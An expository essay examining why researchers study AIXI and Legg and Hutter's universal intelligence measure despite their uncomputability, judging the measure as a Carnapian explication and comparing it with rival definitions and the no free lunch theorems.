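# Why study formal theories of intelligence that cannot be built

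## What a formal theory of intelligence is, and what it is used for

A formal theory of intelligence is a mathematical description of what it means to act well in a world one does not know in advance. The most developed example is universal artificial intelligence. It builds on an ideal method for predicting sequences of data that Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined that method with decision theory to define an ideal agent, which he named AIXI. He and his doctoral student Shane Legg later used the theory to define a measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments.

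No computer can run AIXI, because its definition uses uncomputable quantities, which no program can calculate exactly, however much time and memory it has. Researchers have nevertheless been proving theorems about AIXI for more than twenty years, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) runs to 500 pages. The reason to study an agent that nobody can run depends on what one wants from the theory, which is easier to explain once AIXI has been defined.

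### Action, observation and reward

The theory describes an agent interacting with an environment. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent is a rule that chooses the next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can.

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates the loop with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent must guess how many heads will show before the coins settle. If the guess is right, the agent keeps both coins; otherwise it gets nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses "one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and no agent can expect more. If the coins are badly biased, another guess may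 pay better, and an agent can discover this by keeping count of the heads.

This framework assumes very little. It doesn't specify how the agent works internally, and it allows the environment's response to depend on the entire history of the interaction. It can describe playing chess and, with some imagination, writing a prize-winning novel.

The theory has to specify the date by which the agent should have earned its reward. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that earns 0.1 for 90 cycles while it explores, and 1 in every cycle after that. At cycle 100 the steady agent leads by 50 to 19, but at cycle 1,000 the explorer leads by 919 to 500. Which agent is better depends on how early reward is weighed against late reward. The simplest version of AIXI handles this by giving the agent a fixed lifetime of m cycles and adding up all the reward within it.

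The theory also makes a substantial assumption about reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) holds that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some such quantity, but none of the theory's theorems prove this.

### Programs as hypotheses

If the agent knew its environment, it could choose an action by calculation, though the calculation might be enormous. It does not, so it needs a set of hypotheses and a way to weigh them against the evidence. The weighing is the easier part. Suppose a coin is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, each possibility starts with a weight of one third, and four tosses all give heads. A double-headed coin does this every time, a fair coin once in sixteen and a double-tailed coin never. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the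 results to sum to one. The double-headed coin ends up with a weight of 16/17 and the fair coin with 1/17, so the probability of another head is 33/34.

Bayes' rule does not determine the three hypotheses or their equal weights. We can make them up for a coin game, but not for an agent that might encounter anything.

Solomonoff's answer was to use computer programs as hypotheses. A program that prints the data seen so far and then keeps printing is a guess about what comes next, and the set of all programs contains every guess a computer could express. But far too many programs fit the data. The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 continues with 9 if it consists of the odd numbers, and with 33 if the rule is 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which gives the same first four terms. Nearly everyone prefers 9 because it follows from the simpler rule. Occam's razor is the principle that the simplest hypothesis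 consistent with the observations is the most likely, but "simplest" has always been hard to define.

Kolmogorov complexity gives it an exact sense. Choose a reference machine U, that is, a universal Turing machine, which is in effect a programming language. The complexity K of a string x is the length ℓ, in bits, of the shortest program p that produces x on that machine:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

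A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, since each machine can run an interpreter for the other. No general procedure finds the shortest program, because a shorter candidate may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever produce x.

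From program length one gets a starting distribution, the universal prior. Feed the reference machine a program made of coin flips. The prior probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x:

$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs whose output starts with x, and each additional bit of program halves the weight. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write starts with about a thousandth of the weight, but never with zero. In Legg's example, a C program that prints an endless run of ones takes one short line, while a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. The prior therefore gives the run of ones much more weight, but a predictor using it will still identify π if the digits of π keep arriving.

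Solomonoff induction predicts by updating this prior on the data. The probability of a next symbol is the prior weight of the past data followed by that symbol, divided by the prior weight of the past data alone. To handle noisy sources, one can also give a weight of 2^(−K(ν)) to each probability distribution ν that a program can approximate from below, and mix them all. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

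How good are the predictions? In 1978 Solomonoff compared his method with a forecaster who already knows the true distribution μ that generates the data. At each step, take the squared difference between the two forecasts of the next bit and average it over the sequences that μ might produce. Call the result S. For any computable μ,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \le \frac{\ln 2}{2} K(\mu)$$

For a source that can be described in 100 bits, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 35. A predictor that was off by 0.1 at every step would reach that limit in about 3,500 steps, so the errors must shrink toward zero. The proof relies on the fact that the mixture includes the true source μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), and therefore gives any data at least that fraction of the probability μ gives it. As a result, the bound on the total error grows in proportion to the number of bits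 needed to describe the source. The proof requires only the weak assumption that the source is computable, but the prediction method itself is not computable.

### The AIXI equation

A wrong weather forecast leaves the weather alone, whereas a bad move in chess changes the game. To get from prediction to action, Hutter took the formula for the best agent in a known environment and put a universal prior over environments in the place of the known one. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result on one line, which in slightly shortened notation reads:

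$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle. Q is the set of programs that fit a given sequence of events from the first cycle to the last. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The sum at the far right runs over every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would output exactly these observations and rewards. Each such program is a candidate environment with a weight that depends on its length, so the sum measures how plausible this whole course of events is. AIXI learns only by excluding programs whose output doesn't match what has already happened, since these add nothing to the sum.

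The square bracket contains the reward still to come. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses in a future cycle, and each maximum stands for the agent's best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it chooses again, much as a chess player plans a reply to every possible move of the opponent. The "arg max" at the far left selects the first action of the best plan. In the next cycle, the calculation is repeated with one more observation and reward in the record.

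AIXI's choice can be calculated by hand in a small, made-up case. One cycle remains, and only two programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits with a weight of 1/8 and one of 5 bits with a weight of 1/32. If the short program is the real environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. If the long program is the real environment, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 3. Left scores 1 × 1/8 = 4/32 and right scores 3 × 1/32 = 3/32, so AIXI presses left. If the reward on the right were 5 instead of 3, right would score 5/32 and AIXI would press it, even though the short program would still have four times the weight of the long one.

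The equation determines every action once the sets of actions and percepts, the reference machine and the lifetime are fixed. But Hutter describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but there is no way to tell when it has settled. The equation also has no part for logic, creativity or language. Hutter expects such abilities to emerge wherever they help to collect reward, but concedes that most claims of this sort have not yet been proved.

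### Four uses of the theory

An equation like this can serve different purposes, and the objection that it cannot be run matters more for some than for others.

One can treat a formal theory such as AIXI as a blueprint to be simplified until it fits on a real machine, and judge it by the systems people build from it. Hutter made the first attempt himself with AIXItl, a version that competes only with agents limited to programs of l bits and t computing steps per cycle. He showed that it outperforms all of them in a formal sense. However, its own computing time grows as t·2^l, so each additional bit of program length doubles the time it needs.

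A formal theory of intelligence can also serve as the definition of a concept. Hutter argues for this use with a thought experiment. With unlimited computing power, programming perfect chess would be trivial, because the machine could search every possible game. Programming a machine to drive a car or survive in the wild would not be, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. Some of the difficulty of artificial intelligence is therefore conceptual and would remain even with unlimited computing power. Hutter offers AIXI as a mathematical statement of that part. How good the statement is depends on how well it captures what people mean by intelligence, not on speed.

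The theory also provides bounds, which hold whether or not any system ever reaches them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path to superhuman systems, treats AIXI as the upper bound of Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.

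Finally, specifying an agent fully helps researchers find gaps in their understanding. In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are two machines, each with a working tape that the other cannot reach. The model therefore leaves out embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on and can be changed or destroyed by it. A robot is an embedded agent, since a hammer or a flat battery can stop its computer. Someone who only talks loosely of "an agent in its surroundings" could easily miss this omission. Mathematical analysis revealed other gaps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts one that Jan Leike and Hutter found in 2015, which is that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally, however long it lives. This result is awkward for an account of ideal behaviour, and finding it required an exact definition.

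Uncomputability is a serious objection to using the theory as a blueprint, but a fairly weak one to its other uses. A definition does not have to be a procedure. For example, one can understand what the shortest program for a string is without having any method of finding it. The open questions are whether the definition is right, whether the bounds are informative about agents that can exist, and whether the gaps are in our understanding of intelligence or only in this one model of it.

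### The case as its authors make it

Hutter explains most plainly why he wants a unified theory of induction in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of a university course, where he gives nine reasons. Inventing new rules for every new problem is cumbersome, he writes, and having several theories invites contradiction. Axioms did a great deal for mathematics and logic and should do the same for induction. A single theory gives outsiders a convincing story and some conceptual tools, and it helps to automate induction and science. It also relates the existing narrow methods to one another, which helps us understand and improve them. He considers it necessary for resolving philosophical problems. He adds that unified theories are often beautiful, and that nobody has a convincing argument that the goal is out of reach.

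Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Beauty is more a motive than an argument, and the lack of an impossibility proof shows only that the search is not foolish. The remark about narrow methods is the most substantial because readers can check it. Legg points out that several standard statistical techniques, including maximum likelihood and minimum description length, are related to special cases or restrictions of Solomonoff's scheme. Few of the nine reasons depend on anyone running the theory, and in the same slides Legg asks for a definition of general intelligence that is "mathematical (not computational)".

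In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) compares AIXI with the axioms of set theory, which cleared up paradoxes in the foundations of mathematics, and with quantum electrodynamics, which he calls a complete theory of all chemical processes. His course slides also present the theory of algorithms as a model, since terms such as "Turing machine" and "computation time" have exact meanings there, while most terms in artificial intelligence do not. The comparison with quantum electrodynamics seems the most apt, because a theory can cover a whole field in principle and still be useless for most of its everyday calculations. These theories all succeeded, but their success cannot show that AIXI will succeed too. Hutter was more guarded in 2012, when he likened the status of his theory to that of string theory in physics, a promising candidate for unification. In the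 2009 paper he also admits that "victory cannot be claimed yet" and that AIXI still lacks a convincing notion of optimality.

Legg is the most candid about what the theory had been good for. He wrote in 2008 that its main use so far had been as a theoretical tool for studying the properties of superintelligent machines, though he did not regard this as the original plan. He names the hope that uncomputable models will one day lead to powerful computable ones among the key reasons for studying them, and he reports that the practical methods drawn from them had all been "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". He then spent a chapter asking whether this was due to a lack of ingenuity or to some deeper limit, and found that there were limits. So the authors did want the theory to guide the design of real machines, and their case for it as a tool of understanding is partly one they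 came to stress while practical results were slow to arrive.

Since then, researchers have made some progress in approximating the blueprint on a small scale. The best-known approximation is in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011), by Veness and colleagues. It replaces the set of all programs with small trees that predict the next bit from the last few, using a prior that penalises large trees, and it samples possible futures at random instead of planning exhaustively. Without being told the rules, the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a simplified Pacman in which it received 16 bits of information per cycle instead of the screen. Hutter thought that this finally weakened the complaint that the theory was only a theory, and that a variant might learn hundreds of arcade games. In 2015 a DeepMind neural network with a different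 design learned 49 arcade games from the screen and the score. More recently, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses a version that avoids exhaustive search by learning to predict its own actions. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes neural networks trained on the output of a universal Turing machine so that they learn something like Solomonoff induction, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies how robust such predictors are. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still used small problems to compare a new approximation with the 2011 agent: rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, the three-card poker game and a four-by-four grid. *From AGI to ASI* describes the obstacle as computing power, because brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step up in measured intelligence.

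## Turning a loose concept of intelligence into an exact one

A definition has to meet different standards from a blueprint. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out a set of standards for definitions in the 1940s, when he wanted an exact concept of probability and found scholars using the word in incompatible ways. He called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one "explication". Philosophers call the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum.

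Carnap's own example of explication is "fish." The word once covered whales, but biologists replaced the old concept with a narrower one that excludes them because it was more useful in research, not because anyone had shown the old usage to be false. Carnap thought the starting concept is too vague for it to make good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, so we can only ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than its competitors.

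Carnap used four criteria to judge an exact concept meant to replace a loose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, treats them as matters of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses, though Carnap permitted "considerable differences". It should be exact, with rules of use that tie it to other well-defined concepts. It should be fruitful, helping people state laws and connect theories. And it should be as simple as the other criteria allow. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, illustrates the first criterion by defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but isn't what people mean by the word.

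Carnap also noticed that scientific concepts often progress from a classification ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number ("25 degrees"). The theory of universal artificial intelligence went through the last two steps. Hutter first defined an ordering of agents by intelligence, with AIXI at the top, and he and Legg then developed a measure that gives each agent a number.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a loose concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. On this view, an equation for something else will not help us if we are puzzled about what intelligence is. Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear once someone states them precisely. Pinder, in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, considers the "changes the subject" slogan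 unfair to Strawson's actual critique, but even the slogan is a real challenge here. Carnap's reply covers only puzzles that arise from vagueness, so it does not answer someone who has a fairly definite idea of intelligence and finds that the equation disagrees with it. Whether Legg and Hutter changed the subject therefore depends on how they got from the ordinary concept to the equation, and on what the equation implies about particular agents.

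### From a sentence to an equation

Legg began by collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who devised the first modern intelligence test, stressed judgement and the ability to adapt to circumstances. A century later the psychologist Robert Sternberg described intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. Legg found that most of the definitions involve an individual that deals with something outside itself, can succeed or fail at it, and doesn't know in advance what it will meet. He combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

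Legg deliberately left specific mental capacities out of his definition. In a well-known statement, 52 experts described intelligence as a capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg agrees that people need these capacities to reach their goals, but he treats intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they are, because a machine might succeed by means that no human has. Most disputes about the definition go back to this choice.

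*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) then gives each phrase of the sentence a mathematical counterpart. The "agent" is again a rule for choosing actions, written π, and it may involve chance. A person pressing keys on a keyboard would count as an agent.

"Goals" were harder to formalise because a machine may not understand instructions. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead, as animal trainers do. The environment produces the rewards, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal. They acknowledge the drawback that the agent has to find out what the task is as well as carry it out. A low score could result from failure at either.

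To "achieve" a goal is to collect reward, which brings back the problem of weighing early reward against late reward. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every cycle of delay. With γ = 0.95, an agent looks about 20 cycles ahead. But whatever horizon one chooses, some task needs a longer one, and γ would remain as a dial that anyone could turn to get a different measure. Legg and Hutter avoid the dial by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own timetable of rewards, and an agent's success in environment μ is simply its expected total:

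$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

In the formal definition, "a wide range of environments" means every computable environment of this kind. These environments can involve chance, because only their probabilities must be computable. For example, a program can easily compute the probabilities of coin tosses, though it cannot predict a particular run. Without this restriction, most environments would be infinitely complex, with little structure for any agent to learn.

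The set is still infinite, so its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity, and argue that intelligence tests already do something similar. A test that asks for the next number in a series expects the answer that follows from the simplest rule. They also describe a game in which someone offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" Whenever you say yes, you get the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but in this game a yes to the thirteenth note gets you shot. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. We would still call the first player more intelligent, so the measure should favour choices that make sense on the evidence, even though they sometimes end badly. Legg and Hutter conclude that it should reward agents, on average, for applying Occam's razor correctly, and they give each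 environment a weight that halves with every additional bit in its shortest description:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

E is the set of admissible environments, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ. An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

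The weighting is the step with the least support in the original sentence, since "a wide range" does not imply that simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. But this doesn't determine how fast they should shrink, and the exact weights also depend on the choice of reference machine. Simplicity is also different from ease. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Υ gives this environment a low weight because it is complex, even though it is trivially easy.

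### Three environments and five agents

A made-up case with three environments shows how the sum works. The agent plays two rounds and presses L or R in each.

- Environment A, with a weight of 1/2, pays 0.5 for every L.
- Environment B, with a weight of 1/4, pays 0.5 for every R.
- Environment C, with a weight of 1/8, pays nothing in the first round and 1 in the second if the second press differs from the first.

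The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The table gives its total reward in each one, followed by the weighted sum.

| Agent | A (1/2) | B (1/4) | C (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| L first, then repeat if paid, switch if not | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| R first, then repeat if paid, switch if not | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
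| Toss a coin each round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The third agent presses L first. In A, this press is rewarded, so the agent presses L again and gets 1 in total. In B, the first L gets nothing, so the agent switches to R and gets 0.5. In C, the first press is never rewarded, so the agent switches and gets the full 1. Its score is 1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8 = 0.75. The fourth agent follows the same rule but starts with R. It scores less because its first press is rewarded only in B, which is rarer than A.

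The two agents that respond to what happens outscore those that do not, as one would hope from a measure of intelligence. Legg places only agents that are trying to do badly below the random agent. In this small case, however, the agent that always presses R also scores below the random agent, because always pressing R suits an environment with a low weight.

Legg checks the ordering on a series of slightly cleverer agents. The first keeps a table of which action has been best rewarded after each observation. It fails in an environment much like C, which rewards alternating between two actions, because it doesn't remember its own last move. A second agent with a longer memory solves this, but it fails on a playground slide. At cycle k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), while climbing gives nothing and sliding down in the next cycle gives 2^(−k−1). Over two cycles, climbing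 and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will never choose to climb. A third agent that adds up the next two rewards will. Legg argues that Υ rises at each step, which is the order most people would give. He admits that for more complex agents it is usually hard to tell which of two would score higher.

### Why a definition need not be a test

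Nobody can calculate Υ for a real machine, because K is uncomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg compares his definition with the mathematician Per Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence. Under that definition, an infinite sequence is random when it has no significant regularity of any kind or, equivalently, when no program can compress it significantly. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians run many tests and call a sequence random if it passes them.

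Defining randomness as passing those tests would be practical, but a perfectly regular sequence designed to pass them would then count as random. Legg prefers to define the concept in its strongest form and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. If intelligence is whatever a particular test measures, as the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed in 1923, then a machine built for that test is intelligent by definition. With an independent definition, we can say that the machine has exploited the test.

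This argument seems right, and it answers the complaint that a definition is worthless if nobody can apply it exactly. But it doesn't show that Υ is the right definition. Martin-Löf's concept of randomness has stronger support, because two different ideas, the absence of regularity and the impossibility of compression, define the same sequences as random. Such agreement is evidence that a definition has captured something real. Legg and Hutter carefully derive their equation from a single sentence, but they have no second, independent way of reaching it.

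A definition can still guide a test. Suppose an examiner tries the always-L agent only in environments A and B. The agent earns 0.5, and the untested environment C could add at most 0.125, so the agent's full score lies between 0.5 and 0.625. For the real Υ, Legg suggests generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results. An examiner wouldn't know the true weights, but the length of any program that produces an environment gives a minimum for that environment's weight, because the shortest such program can't be longer. Legg also considers replacing K with a computable complexity measure that accounts for running time.

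In 2008, Legg compared eleven tests and definitions of machine intelligence and gave his own a "yes" on nine desirable properties and a "no" on being practical. Legg and Veness tried to approximate his measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and noted that it was not straightforward to build a practical test from a quantity that a program can only approach in the limit.

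### Hard cases

Legg compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a program that can only learn to predict sequences such as 0000… and 1111…. The second program has the higher universal intelligence because the measure gives less weight to tasks that take more bits to describe. Chess takes far more bits to describe than a run of zeros, and if the difference were only 100 bits, chess would have about 10^30 times less weight. Deep Blue can do nothing but play chess, so its score is tiny.

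Legg concedes that intuition suggests the opposite order, but he replies that such extreme cases only occur with artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He is right about humans. Psychologists have found for a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g, for general intelligence. But Legg is defining *machine* intelligence, and machines are artificial constructions. A machine that can do hard things may still fail at easy ones. His reply is not enough, because such uneven abilities have turned out to be common in artificial intelligence.

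Part of Legg's answer holds up. Most people would agree that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence, and would give the same reason he does, that it would have been useless if someone had changed the rules of chess, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. A low score for Deep Blue is therefore reasonable. The constant-sequence predictor's high relative score looks wrong, and it results from the steep weighting, the part of the equation least connected to ordinary usage.

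In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for human in conversation. It does nothing but look up replies in an enormous table, which contains a suitable answer to everything anyone might say. Block argued that such a machine would behave intelligently without being intelligent.

The example applies fully to Υ. In the theory an agent is a rule from histories to actions, and one can always write such a rule as a table. The best agent in the L/R game needs only three entries: press L at the start, L after a reward and R after no reward. If a game has 100 rounds and two possible responses in each, the table needs about 10^30 entries, which is impractical but finite. Since no environment gives more than 1 in total reward, the larger the table, the less reward remains to be earned after it runs out. A large enough finite table can therefore come as close as one likes to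 any agent's score.

Legg answers that if a machine can solve a huge range of problems, it makes no difference whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table". He responds similarly to the philosopher John Searle's argument that a system might behave as if it understood Chinese without understanding anything, saying that understanding matters only if it affects performance. This position is consistent, and reasonable for somebody who wants to know what a machine can do. However, Block asked whether the right behaviour is enough for intelligence, and Legg settles that question by defining the word so that it is. On this point Strawson's objection succeeds, and Legg comes close to welcoming it. He says that if intelligence turns out to be an essentially human concept, then he is interested in something "more general and powerful".

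A score can also understate an agent's ability. Someone who understands the L/R game perfectly but is bored and presses R twice scores 0.25, the same as an agent that can only press R. Legg gives the examples of a child who rushes through an intelligence test to go outside and play, and the physicist Stephen Hawking without his wheelchair and talking computer. He replies that when we call someone intelligent, we mean that they would perform well in some reasonable set-up. A blind person may need an oral test, and a reluctant child "some kind of a bribe".

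That is a fair account of how we use the word, but Υ measures only what an agent does, not what it would do in a better set-up. We could repair this by taking the agent's highest score over all reasonable set-ups, but then we would have to define "reasonable". If a set-up may contain a translator between the agent and the world, a clever enough translator could do the work itself and make a brick look intelligent. The repair makes Υ more similar to the ordinary concept but less exact, so Carnap's first two criteria conflict here.

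Legg also answers anyone whose intuitions disagree with Υ by comparing intelligence to energy. Someone who says they are full of energy means something related to energy in physics, but not quite the same thing, and we don't conclude that the physicists are wrong. People use "intelligence" in several inconsistent ways, so no precise definition could match them all.

Carnap would have agreed, as his whale example shows. But physicists can overrule everyday talk about energy because their concept has been so fruitful. Energy is conserved, several independent ways of measuring it agree, and engineers rely on it daily. Researchers have used Υ to prove theorems about ideal agents, but they have no comparable law that connects an agent's score with anything people observe. The comparison shows that a technical concept may depart from ordinary usage, but in Υ's case results have yet to justify this.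 Until then, a clash with intuition counts against Υ to some degree.

### Rival definitions

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence differently in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He objects to treating skill itself as intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Under his definition, a system is more intelligent than another if it becomes more skilled at unfamiliar tasks from the same starting knowledge and amount of experience.

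The two definitions can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents play the L/R game repeatedly. The first starts with the three-entry table already installed. The second starts by pressing at random and works out the best rule after 20 games, after which the two play identically. The first earns more reward in total, so it does better on Legg and Hutter's measure, at least for this game. The second does better on Chollet's, because it learned from little experience while the first learned nothing. Slow learning lowers an agent's Υ, because the agent earns less while it learns, but Υ is not reduced to account for what the agent knew at the start.

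Chollet's approach therefore shows where an ability came from. It also gives a natural answer to Block, since the giant table consists entirely of built-in knowledge. But applying it requires knowing how much knowledge a system started with and how much experience it has had, and one cannot infer these from its behaviour. Chollet's full formula measures these amounts with the same algorithmic information theory that Legg and Hutter use, so it is no more computable than theirs.

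In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) adopts four criteria much like Carnap's and defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which includes limits on computing. AIXI lacks knowledge of its environment but has unlimited computing power, so it would hardly count as intelligent under this definition.

A third approach begins with what psychologists know about people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the study of human intelligence, where a definition already exists. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines an AI as generally intelligent if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification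 of human mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. An AI is scored on ten broad abilities from the theory, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 out of 10 for working memory and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the score.

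Υ hides such gaps because it is a single number. Each row of the L/R table is a small profile, and it shows that one adaptive agent is weak in environment B and the other in A. Their scores of 0.75 and 0.625 do not reveal this. GPT-5's profile also shows why Legg's reply about Deep Blue is too quick. It would be very surprising if a human with full marks in mathematics completely failed to store new memories, but GPT-5 had both results.

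The human reference point limits what this definition can cover. A score of 100 per cent means matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so the scale has no room for anything better, and the tests would make little sense for a fly or a thermostat. The weights are also a matter of choice. Like Υ, the total is a weighted sum, but it covers ten abilities instead of infinitely many environments, and its weights are equal instead of steeply falling. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with drawing on a century of careful test construction, but points out that psychologists did not develop their theory to judge machines. How to adapt the tests, how to weight the abilities and what counts as a pass were all decided later, and those decisions need to be disclosed.

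Carnap concluded that people were using the word "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may be another such word. Legg asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult is ahead on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because the child would lose marks for general knowledge and mathematics, but the child may well be ahead on Chollet's, having learned so much from so little. The answer under Υ depends on whether the child would learn fast enough to make up for the reward lost through inexperience, in total across every computable environment, which nobody can calculate.

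## Whether an exact measure of intelligence can be objective

An agent's Υ depends on how much weight each environment gets. If someone has to choose the weights, the score reflects that choice as well as the agent's ability. Weighting every environment equally would avoid the choice, but then all agents would get the same score.

### When every problem counts the same

This result comes from the study of search. Suppose a program is looking for the highest point on a landscape it cannot see, and can check the height of one spot at a time. A hill-climbing program moves to the highest neighbouring spot, and a hill-descending program moves to the lowest. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that the climber does not find higher ground on average. They considered every possible way of assigning a finite set of heights to a finite number of spots,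 and counted only visits to new spots. Averaged over all these landscapes, every search method performs equally well, including checking spots at random. A method that does better than random search on some landscapes must do worse, on average, on the rest.

The reason is easier to see in prediction, where a similar theorem holds. A sequence of three bits can take eight forms. A predictor sees the first bit and guesses the second, then sees the second and guesses the third. The table gives the number of correct guesses, out of two, for three simple predictors.

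| Sequence | Repeat the last bit | Switch from the last bit | Always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No rule could do better. Whatever the first two bits are, exactly two of the eight sequences begin with them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess about the third bit is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of the second bit, and of every later bit in a longer sequence.

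### From the theorem to "no general intelligence"

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, report that people often cite the no free lunch theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. The theorems can also seem to rule out general intelligence. A generally intelligent agent would do better than others across all problems, and no agent does. On this argument, what looks like general ability must be a good fit to some special class of problems, offset by failure on others.

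The argument depends on giving every problem the same weight. Lattimore and Hutter ask us to imagine that the sky has been blue for the last 1,000 years. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of sky colours must consider a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. This amounts to a firm belief that the past is no evidence about the future, though it may look like having no opinion. Also, fewer than one in a thousand long bit sequences can be compressed by more than ten bits, so an equally weighted average over all of them is mostly an average over noise that nobody could predict.

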